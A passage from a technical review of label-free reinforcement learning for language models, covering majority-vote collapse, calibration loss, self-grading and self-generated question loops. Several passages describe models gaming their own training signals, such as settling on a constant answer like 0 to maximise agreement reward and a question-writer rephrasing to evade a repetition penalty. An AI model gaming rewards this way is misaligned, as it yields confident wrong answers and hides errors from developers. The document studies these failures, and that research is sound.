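The difference between families probably comes from what the models learned earlier. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems with several kinds of weak supervision, including rewards computed from the model's own output. Qwen models improved on test problems after training on mathematics and science, but not after training on graph problems, which are rare in ordinary training text. Llama models failed to generalise in all three subjects. When the researchers gave a Llama base model more mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it improved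 in settings where it had previously failed. Whether a model will collapse therefore depends more on its preparation for the particular kind of question than on its family.

These results apply only to a limited extent when there are no labels. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and kept only those questions the model solved between 1 and 15 times. This filter removed every question for which all 16 solutions were wrong, but a developer needs the true answers to apply it.

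They also found that Llama models needed at least 512 questions to generalise meaningfully from true answers. With only eight questions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum training reward within 55 steps, compared with 302 for a Qwen mathematics model, and improved less on the test problems. If the same holds for training on votes, a question set small enough to avoid collapse may be too small to teach a poorly prepared model anything general. No single experiment has yet tested both the collapse and the failure to generalise.

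### How a shared bias grows

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mathematical explanation of why the number of questions matters. Some parameters affect the answer to only one question, while others shift the answers to all questions in the same direction, for example towards a particular number or format. Training updates these shared parameters on every question, but it updates a question-specific parameter only when that question comes up.

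The model is simple enough to solve. Each of N questions has two possible answers, which can be called yes and no, and the policy's preference on question i is a logit z_i. A positive logit favours yes and a negative one favours no. With three votes per question, an update on one question changes its logit by an average amount proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of yes. F is positive when the model leans towards yes and negative when it leans towards no, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. It approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

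Ding then connects the questions by writing each logit as

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to question i alone, v is shared by all the questions, and the *coupling* λ sets how strongly v affects them. With a step size of η, each logit changes on average at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions).

The first term is the sharpening of the question itself. It shrinks as N grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term is the shared drift, which doesn't shrink, because every update adds to the shared parameter.

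Suppose half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, all equally strongly. The average of F is then zero, so the shared parameter doesn't move on average. But votes are random, so a few steps will by chance favour yes slightly more often than no. The outcome depends on whether that small push then grows or shrinks.

If a model's logits are +0.5 on questions where it leans towards yes and −0.5 on questions where it leans towards no, it gives its preferred answer 62% of the time in both groups. F is 0.058 for the first group and −0.058 for the second. Raising every logit by 0.1 strengthens F to 0.067 in the first group and weakens it to −0.047 in the second. The average F is now about +0.01, so training pushes the model further towards yes on all the questions, which raises the average again.

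The same push fades if the model starts more confident. With logits of +2 and −2, the preferred answer has a probability of 88%. Moving every logit up by 0.1 brings F to 0.076 for the yes questions and −0.084 for the no questions. The average is slightly negative, which moves the logits back down. The boundary between the two cases is a logit of ln(2 + √3), about 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 79%.

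### The critical number of questions

A shared push can therefore grow only while the questions are still undecided, and their own sharpening gradually ends that period. Ding treats this as a race. The logarithm of the push grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), where a is the size of the logits and F′ is the slope of F. Meanwhile, a itself grows at the rate ηF(a)/N. Dividing one rate by the other, and adding up the growth from the initial logit a to the boundary, shows that the push is multiplied in total by

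exp(λ² N ln[F*/F(a)]),

where F* is the value of F at the boundary, about 0.096. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, so the shared push has longer to grow.

Let δ be the initial size of the push, or *seed*. Collapse occurs when the push grows to about 1, which is enough to reverse the questions that lean the other way. The critical number of questions is therefore approximately

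N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

With a coupling of 0.3, an initial logit of 0.5 and a seed of 0.01, the numerator is 4.61 and the denominator is 0.09 × 0.514 = 0.046, which gives about 100 questions. A seed of 0.01 changes a probability of 62% by less than a quarter of a percentage point. With 50 questions, the seed grows about tenfold, to 0.1, and the questions settle on their separate answers. With 100, it grows about a hundredfold, to 1, and the questions that lean towards no begin to switch.

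The table shows how the result changes with each quantity.

| Coupling λ | Initial logit a (probability of preferred answer) | Seed δ | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 (62%) | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 (62%) | 0.01 | about 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 (62%) | 0.001 | about 150 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 (73%) | 0.01 | about 890 |
| 0.3 | above 1.32 (79%) | 0.01 | none: the push always shrinks |

Confidence at the start of training has a large effect, which fits both the early collapse of base models, whose output is more random, and the stable runs on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose one version of that subset by majority size, so the model had already nearly settled on many of its answers. This account also fits their suggestion that a small set stops supplying a signal, since questions in a small set settle before the shared push has grown.

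Above the critical number, the model ends up giving the same answer to every question, and the majority-vote reward goes to 1. If the right answers are evenly divided between yes and no, accuracy falls to 50%. On competition problems, where right answers vary widely, a constant answer is right on only a few problems, so accuracy falls much further.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding first tested the formula in simulations that used actual random votes and small batches. Collapse began abruptly as the number of questions increased, and the critical number varied with the coupling and initial confidence roughly as predicted. Models that started above the boundary never collapsed, even in much longer runs. The same pattern held with GRPO, larger groups of votes, more than two answers and questions with different levels of confidence.

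The formula gives only an approximate number. In the simulations, collapse began when the exponent λ² N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6, while a seed of 0.01 requires 4.6. For a coupling of 0.3 and an initial logit of 0.5, an exponent of 2.6 corresponds to about 56 questions instead of 100. The seed comes from random variation in the votes, so a developer can't look it up.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, with majority-vote rewards. Changing the output layer to remove the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring that direction brought collapse back. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed cause, because the intervention changed the shared direction itself. Collapse was also more common when there were more training questions and when the starting model was less confident.

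Predictions based on measurements before training ranked runs by their risk of collapse reasonably well, but they underestimated how often collapse happened and matched the outcomes no better than a rule that always predicted it. One reason is that a network has a second, protective kind of coupling. When sharpening the model's answers to one question also helps it settle its separate answers to others, those questions leave the dangerous period sooner, and adding more of them may stop increasing the risk. This protection weakened as the Transformer's internal features changed during training. High initial confidence therefore does not guarantee stability in a network, although it does in the simplified model.

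A real network can also have more than one bias shared across questions. Ding added a bonus for keeping the answers varied across each batch. This stopped the network from drifting towards one answer for everything, but another shared bias then became unstable, and accuracy still fell.

None of these tests used a full-size language model. He and colleagues found a range of 128 to 512 questions, which is close to the example of 100, but different values for the coupling or seed would move the critical number well outside that range. The experiments on language models support the claim that more questions and less confidence increase the risk, although the evidence for the size effect comes mainly from one small model. The claim that a shared bias is responsible and the formula for the critical number are based on mathematics, simulations and a small Transformer.

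### Errors that cancel in one batch

This account is consistent with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that the errors of wrong majorities almost completely cancel when a batch combines many questions. In Ding's model, they also cancel at the start, because the average of F is zero when half the questions lean each way. Collapse begins with the small remainder that random votes leave, which grows because each update changes the votes that produce the next one.

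Wilson and colleagues measured most of their gradients at fixed parameters, where this feedback can't operate. The average cosine between errors on different questions was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The average would also be 0.0004 if all the errors shared a component equal to 2% of their length and were otherwise unrelated. The measurement is therefore compatible with no shared error, but also with one large enough to matter after many steps.

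They found that errors at different steps were slightly aligned, which leaves the same possibility open. Their runs may have stopped long before a shared error became visible. They lasted only 26 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after several hundred, although training speeds differ too much to compare step counts directly.

Larger batches also help less than the gradient results suggest. In Ding's model, quadrupling the batch size halves the seed, but the critical number of questions depends on the seed's logarithm, so in the example it rises only from about 100 to 115. If the developer also raises the step size in proportion to the batch, as is common, the critical number doesn't change. Researchers could test whether the errors on different questions begin to align before the model collapses by repeating the gradient measurements every few dozen steps of a DAPO run,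 continuing past the peak in accuracy.

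## What happens to confidence and self-grading

As in the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, training on agreement can make a model overconfident while its answers are still improving. If the model is already overconfident, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widens. Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly on 100 questions, and on each question it gives its favourite answer 80% of the time. The favourite is right on 70 questions, and on the other 30 the right answer gets 10% of the samples. A single answer to each question would then produce, on average, 56 correct answers from the 70 questions (80% of 70) and 3 from the other 30 (10% of 30), for an accuracy of 59%.

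If training makes the model always give its original majority answer, single answers become as accurate as majority answers, which are still right 70% of the time, and test scores rise by 11 points. But agreement also rises, from 80% to 100%, so anyone who reads it as the chance of being right would overestimate the majority's accuracy by 30 points instead of 10.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure this gap as *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

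ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

In the example, all the majority answers fall into a single bin, so their ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence is informative. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ECE can also fall without any change in confidence. If a model always assigns 95% confidence, an increase in accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers its ECE from 0.35 to 0.25.

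"Confidence" can mean vote share, token probability, or a number the model outputs when prompted for its confidence. Studies use different measures, so their expected calibration error (ECE) values are rarely comparable.

### Agreement under votes and under true labels

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster with votes. It soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Training on votes raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but the model still agreed with itself far more often than it was right.

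Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 62.7%. That is not a fair target for training on votes, because the model was tested on the same problems it was trained on and could have memorized their answers. The gap between the two methods also varied by model. Averaged over three sets of problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.6% when trained on votes and 78.7% when trained on true answers, while Qwen3-8B reached 62.1% and 63.2%.

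Yang and colleagues blame the rapid growth in agreement for limiting accuracy. They tried giving less weight to questions on which the model produced very few different answers. Their full method, which includes this penalty, kept the share of answers matching the majority well below its usual level, but the penalty itself raised average accuracy by less than a point on each of five models. High agreement may therefore be more a sign of the limit on accuracy than its cause.

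### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Some training methods reward a model for stating accurate confidence as well as for answering correctly. One of them, RLCR, uses true labels and gives each answer the reward

correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time, the model earns the most on average by stating 0.7.

*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two substitutes for the true label in the confidence part of this reward. The first is the majority label, which counts an answer as correct if it matches the majority. In the 100-question example, this would teach the model to state full confidence in all 100 favourite answers, including the 30 wrong ones. The second is the answer's share of the vote, which would teach the model to state 80% confidence, only 10 points above its actual accuracy of 70%.

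Vote shares approach 100% as training makes the model's answers more consistent, and confidence targets based on current votes would rise with them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could then settle on one wrong answer with confidence near 1. They therefore store the original model's votes and replace only 1% of the stored values after each pass through the questions. After ten passes, about 90% of the target still comes from the original votes.

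The table gives the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on two mathematics competitions and two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA. Both label-free methods trained on the test questions without their answers. The last row shows RLCR, which trained on other mathematics problems with true labels.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.822 |
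| Majority labels | 0.249 | 0.450 | 0.751 | 0.847 |
| Vote shares | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.330 |
| True labels, other problems | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.730 | 0.633 |

Across this model and a smaller one, majority labels lowered ECE in six of eight comparisons. This differs from the 100-question example partly because these models were extremely overconfident to begin with. On NQ, Qwen3-8B was right 9.6% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 97%. Greater accuracy also accounts for some of the improvement. On AMC, accuracy rose by 9.7 points while ECE fell by 8.9, which suggests that average confidence hardly moved.

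But AUROC fell in six of the eight comparisons, though once only very slightly. For the smaller model on HotpotQA, it fell from 0.703 to 0.554, which is close to chance. Training on majority labels brought average confidence nearer to average accuracy in most cases, but usually made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Vote shares did better than majority labels on both measures in all eight comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the confidence reward and kept only the reward for agreeing with the majority answer, accuracy held up, but calibration was much worse.

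They also prove that training on vote shares approximates training on the true chance of being right. The two objectives differ by at most twice the average distance between an answer's vote share and its chance of being right. In the 100-question example, if each of the less common answers gets 10% of the samples, that distance is about 0.35. The theorem then limits the difference to 0.70, but the difference can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees little when many of a model's majority answers are confident but wrong.

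*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent, but it treats calibration as an exception. A model's stated confidence should match its accuracy, which the model can't compute without an external source of truth.

### Overconfidence after training on true answers

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the rewards are correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with true answers made it more accurate but also raised a measure of its overconfidence on AIME 2024 from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a trained Llama model assigned higher probabilities to its own responses than the original model did to its own. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.210 after ordinary GRPO, which reduced the randomness of the output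 almost to zero. A penalty that preserved more of this randomness lowered the ECE to 0.125. These methods give a correct answer the same reward whether or not the model was sure of it, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to stay unsure.

True labels and votes differ most on questions where the most common answer is wrong. In the 100-question example, true labels would reward the right answer on the other 30 questions, even though it starts at only 10%. If training succeeded, accuracy and agreement would both rise to 100%, closing the gap between them. Training on votes makes the answers to those 30 questions unanimously wrong. True labels offer no such protection on new questions, where *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* measured the increase.

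There seem to be no published ECE measurements for models trained on self-certainty or low entropy, but some runs leave little doubt that calibration worsens. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH fell to zero for a Qwen3 model and a Llama model. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence. Rahman and colleagues found that training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps for a Qwen mathematics model that remained stable when trained on votes. In contrast, self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards for He and colleagues, so stability appears to depend on the model as well as the reward.

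### Disagreement as a lost warning

Disagreement among a model's samples is one of the few signs of error that a developer can observe without an answer key. A well-known way to measure it is *semantic entropy*. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ p ln p, summed over the groups,

where p is the share of answers in a group. As *SEED-GRPO* (2025) explains, ordinary entropy can be high when a model merely phrases the same answer in different ways, and grouping by meaning avoids this. In the cinema example, eight answers that split 5–2–1 have a semantic entropy of 0.90. Eight identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0, right or wrong.

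Semantic entropy is only modestly good at detecting wrong answers, even before a model is trained on its own agreement. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 on HotpotQA for three small models, which means a wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a right one about two-thirds of the time.

Full sharpening removes such a warning. Suppose that in the 100-question example the correct favourite answers get 86% of the samples and the wrong ones 66%, which still averages 80%. Before sharpening, someone with time to check 30 answers could find every error by checking the 30 with the lowest agreement. Afterwards, all 100 questions have 100% agreement, so they would have to choose 30 at random, which would uncover nine errors on average and leave 21.

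No study seems to have measured how well disagreement identifies errors on the same questions before and after training on votes. The closest evidence is from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), which studied training on preferences. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. On questions where all ten agree, every method based on disagreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all the scores are tied. The entropy of individual tokens still gave a weak signal on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

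Liu tracked the share across the stages of another model's training. It was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But for a model trained with a different recipe that also included DPO, the share was only 0.5%. The figures also depend heavily on the method used to judge whether two answers mean the same. In a larger test of 790 questions, one method found a single meaning on 40% and another on 79%. ScPO, which Prasad and colleagues used to train on frequent and rare answers, has the same kind of loss as DPO, so Liu's results make it plausible that training on agreement weakens this warning, but they don't measure by how much.

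Once a model's samples agree, it is hard to restore the warning that disagreement gave by teaching the model to state its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence levels derived from ten samples per question. Nearly all the training targets were high, so the model could best match them by claiming 95% confidence for everything. Confidence targets taken from a fully sharpened model would cause the same problem, which is another reason to save votes from before training.

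With true labels, a developer can reward disagreement among wrong answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the others in their group and for incorrect answers that disagree with them. This would keep wrong answers scattered, so that agreement remained a sign of correctness, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Detecting collapse has a similar limit. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, and that hiding the wrong ones kept training stable. A developer without true labels could not measure this decline or tell which pseudo-labels to hide.

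### Models that grade their own answers

For essays or advice, where votes don't work, some developers have the model grade its answers instead. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced a widely copied version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024):

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model reads a set of grading instructions and scores each answer.
3. A program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
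4. DPO trains the model to favour the answer with the higher score.
5. The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The first model had learned from human-written answers and from model-written gradings that agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. Yuan and colleagues reported that the trained model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, and its grading both improved over three rounds.

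Self-grading can add information if a model recognises mistakes that it sometimes makes, but it adds little if the same misunderstanding affects both its answers and its grading. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and its grader passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right 91% of the time. If the grader misses the same mistakes and passes 80% of the wrong answers instead, a passing answer is right only 72% of the time.

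In the cinema example with the special price for under-fives, the right answer is 40. Two of the model's eight answers are 40 and five are 42. If the model also overlooks the special price when grading, it might give five marks to each answer of 42 and three to each of the others, for an average grade of 4.25. After training on these grades, every answer is 42 and the average grade is 5, but accuracy has fallen from 25% to zero.

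Later methods try to identify grades that are too uncertain to use. *CREAM* (2024) points out that treating every grade as correct can lead to overconfident mistakes, especially when two answers are similar in quality. It compares the current model's ranking of the answers with an earlier ranking and relies less on pairs whose order has changed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares a model's written verdict as a judge with the preference implied by how much DPO has raised the probability of each answer. The two judgements often disagreed. Training them to agree, and using only the pairs on which they did, improved the model's results on alignment and grading tests.

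Both methods can filter out grades that vary by chance, but they can't detect a stable mistake, because the old and new rankings, or the verdict and the implied preference, come from models with nearly the same knowledge. In the cinema example, all these judgments could put 42 ahead of 40.

### Preference for one's own answers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies of *self-preference*, the tendency of language models to favour text they generated themselves. In a self-rewarding loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so a general preference for its own text would not change the ranking, but a preference for its most typical answers or for a confident tone would. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models, the separate graders used in training on human preferences, often favoured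 confident responses whether or not they were correct, and training on those grades made the answering model overconfident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that training on human feedback tends to make models state too much confidence in their own responses.

Huang, Li and colleagues studied what happens when a model repeatedly comments on its own answers and revises them. They tested Llama 2 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and measured confidence from the token probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise over the rounds. With the simplest prompts, Llama 2's accuracy also fell. The DeepSeek model's accuracy dipped and then improved, but its ECE stayed high throughout. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction improved both accuracy and calibration for Llama 2 but harmed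 both for the DeepSeek model.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of a model's earlier answers from the effect of repeating the question. When GPT-5.2 built on its own answers over five turns, its expected calibration error (ECE) ended at 0.629, nearly double the baseline. When it answered the question independently each time, ECE generally fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE dropped from 0.327 to almost zero with independent repetition but stayed at about 0.333 when the model built on its own answers. The prompting experiments changed no parameters, so they show only that a model's own answers can distort its confidence within a conversation. There is much less evidence that a full self-rewarding loop raises the grades a model gives itself without improving its answers than there is for the equivalent effect with votes and self-certainty.

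### Rewarding a grader for agreeing with itself

A developer can also apply the vote to the grading. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. The model judges each pair eight times. A program scores each verdict −1 for the first response or +1 for the second, averages the scores, and adds the result to the average of the labels from earlier passes. The sign of the total becomes the new pseudo-label. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, giving an average of −0.25, but three of the four earlier labels favoured the second, giving +0.5. The total is +0.25, so the label remains with the second response.

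A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and -1 if it doesn't. Matching verdicts get another 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar to the rest of the group. The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two main models, on five benchmarks with known preferences.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
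| None | 78.6 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Human labels | 80.0 | 64.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 51.1 | 69.8 |
| Majority votes alone | 81.6 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 52.3 | 69.5 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 71.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 70.9 to 73.5, while with human labels it reached 72.5. These are outside measures, so the improvement isn't just the grader agreeing with itself. The labels from earlier passes mattered most. Without them, the larger model's average fell to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's.

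But for the smaller model, most of the advantage over human labels comes from JudgeBench, which counts a verdict as right only if the grader picks the right response in both orders. A grader can score higher on such a test just by becoming more consistent. If it is right 70% of the time in each order and its errors in the two orders are unrelated, it passes 49% of the pairs. If its accuracy stays at 70% but it always gives the same verdict in both orders, it passes 70%.

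Liang and colleagues scored RewardBench both ways, which allows a more direct comparison. With ordinary scoring, ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 0.3 points (80.3 to 80.0). When a verdict had to be right in both orders, it led by 2.8 points (74.2 to 71.4). Most of its advantage on this benchmark therefore came from giving the same verdict in both orders, rather than from choosing the better response more often. That consistency is useful in a grader, since the order of two responses shouldn't matter.

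Liang and colleagues also tested whether similar critiques lead to better verdicts by adding a reward for the least similar ones. The average over RewardBench and JudgeBench fell from 68.2 to 65.8, which they take as evidence that similar critiques support more reliable judgements. The loss was all on JudgeBench, which fell from 56.1 to 50.6, while RewardBench rose from 80.3 to 81.2. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so order may not explain the whole difference between them. Still, the experiment doesn't show that repeatable verdicts are generally more accurate.

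The pseudo-labels' accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% during training. The grader and its labels could therefore improve together over 320 steps, which is much more encouraging than the declines in long runs on mathematics. When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong pseudo-labels and trained again, the average only changed from 73.5 to 73.3, so those errors did little damage. However, the researchers used human labels to filter the data before training, discarding every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human preference. A developer without human labels could discard every unanimous pair, but couldn't tell which of those pairs the grader had judged wrongly.

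## Loops in which a model makes its own questions and training data

The methods described so far train on questions that people wrote, but some developers have the model write the questions too. Most of these systems still take their labels from the model's own votes, so mistakes can enter through both the questions and the answers. Each round also starts from a model that earlier mistakes have altered. Yang and colleagues warn that the parts of such a loop can adapt to one another while independently measured performance stagnates or falls.

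### One round of the loop

The details vary, but a typical round has five steps, and errors can enter or spread at each of them:

1. A question-writer, usually a copy of the model, produces several thousand questions. Some have no answer because they omit a condition or contradict themselves, and many repeat one another in different words.
2. A second copy, the solver, answers each question several times, and a program takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label. The label may be wrong, and if the question has no answer, no label can be right.
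3. A filter keeps the questions on which the solver agreed with itself neither too much nor too little. It uses only the votes, so it can't tell a hard question from a faulty one.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the solver with the majority-vote reward, which makes wrong labels more probable as answers.
5. The updated solver supplies the labels for the next round. In some systems its votes also determine the question-writer's reward, so its mistakes influence which questions come next.

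### Two loops that label by vote

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 problems from the MATH training set, without their answers. The model wrote new problems after reading eight examples at a time, two from the original 500 and six it had written earlier. A program removed near-copies, problems that referred to pictures, and problems of unusual length. It also removed problems on which the most common of 16 answers had less than 20% or more than 80% of the votes. One round covered 7,500 problems.

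Three rounds of SeRL raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 52.6%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.2% to 75.8%. Three more rounds made little difference, leaving the models at 52.0% and 76.1%. One round of training on 7,500 MATH problems with their true answers gave 49.7% and 74.8%, slightly better than one round of SeRL, which gave 48.6% and 74.2%.

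Without the filter, the Llama model's accuracy fell to 11.6%, and its solutions began to end in 0 regardless of the problem. One of them correctly converted the point (0, 3) to the polar coordinates (3, π/2) and then gave 0 as the final answer. Fang and colleagues attribute this to problems that were too hard for the model to answer consistently. The upper limit may matter just as much, because a model that answers 0 to everything agrees with itself more than 80% of the time, so the filter would drop those problems. The experiment removed both limits at once, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

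Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the 500 starting problems. They made two copies of one base model and trained the question-writer to produce questions that divide the solver. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, a question earns

1 − 2 × |majority share − 1/2|,

where the majority share is the fraction of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which should favour questions at the edge of the solver's ability. It also favours some faulty questions. Suppose the writer asks what three adults and one child pay at the cinema but leaves out the child's price. If half the solver's answers assume half price and the other half assume full price, the question earns the maximum of 1. The complete question, on which five of eight answers agree, would earn only 0.75.

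In each round the writer proposed 8,000 questions, and the solver trained on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. After three rounds, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.6% to 53.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Two models derived from Llama gained between two and three points. (The paper's text gives slightly different gains for the Qwen models from those in its results table.)

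### The accuracy of the labels

Huang and colleagues also checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The first-round solver's accuracy on the same three sets fell from 59% to 53% and then 47%, so the questions had become harder for it.

A second check used Google's Gemini as the judge and included smaller models. The last column comes from a variant in which one model both wrote and answered the questions.

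| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The two checks differ by 14 points on the third round of the 4-billion-parameter model, so the exact level is uncertain. But both show a steep decline while the model's test scores were still rising.

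Performance did not start to decline at any particular level of label accuracy. The smallest model got worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline. When one model played both roles, its performance peaked in the first round and its labels were less accurate throughout than with separate models. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

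### Faulty and repeated questions

Labels deteriorate partly because the questions get harder and partly because fewer of them are valid. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds and had a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judge samples of 200 questions. It judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, it judged 27.6% valid.

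Huang and colleagues expected the filter to improve quality, because low agreement often points to an ambiguous question. The filter does remove those questions, but it also removes ones with nearly unanimous answers, which are more likely to be well posed. The second effect seems to have been larger here. The filter may still be worth keeping, since the solver learns nothing from questions it always answers the same way, and R-Zero's average score fell by almost two points without it.

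To measure the harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 (40%) were faulty in one set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other. Training on the set with faulty questions barely raised the model's score, from 46.2% to 46.5%, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9%.

Label accuracy also collapsed on the valid questions. By the tenth round, the solver's majority answer was right on 2.06% of them, or about two of the roughly one hundred sampled. Li and colleagues counted unresolved cases as wrong, which lowers the figure somewhat. The same solver still averaged 34.6% on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. It had lost much of its ability, but far less than its label accuracy suggests, so a loop's training data can deteriorate much more than the model does.

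The questions became repetitive too. In the first round, the five most common types made up 17% of the solver's training questions, and by the fifth they made up 69%. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so a writer can avoid it by rephrasing. In one sample, the penalty split the most common type of question into 22 groups, each small enough to be penalized only slightly. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that the penalty applies only within a batch, so the writer can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds.

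Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, a loop that addresses both problems. Before the loop starts, they train the solver to reject faulty questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The writer loses reward when more than half of the solver's responses reject a question. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others, and the writer gets no reward if any of the eight is essentially the same task. If 10% of the other questions are of the same type, a new question passes this check with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If 30% are, the probability falls to 6%.

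R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in its tenth round, by which time R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%. Its majority answers were then right on only 54.7% of valid questions, so a loop can keep its gains despite many wrong labels if nearly all its questions make sense. Without the feedback on validity, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Unlike R-Zero, however, R-Quest is not a closed loop, because its solver first learned to recognise faulty questions from a stronger model's examples and continued to practise on those examples in every round.

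### Letting a computer settle the answer

*Absolute Zero*, a 2025 system that also writes its own tasks, checks answers by running code instead of voting. In one kind of task, the model writes a short program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. The system doesn't use programs that fail to run. If a ticket-pricing program returns 40 for three adults and a four-year-old, 40 is the right answer, even if seven of the solver's eight predictions are 42.

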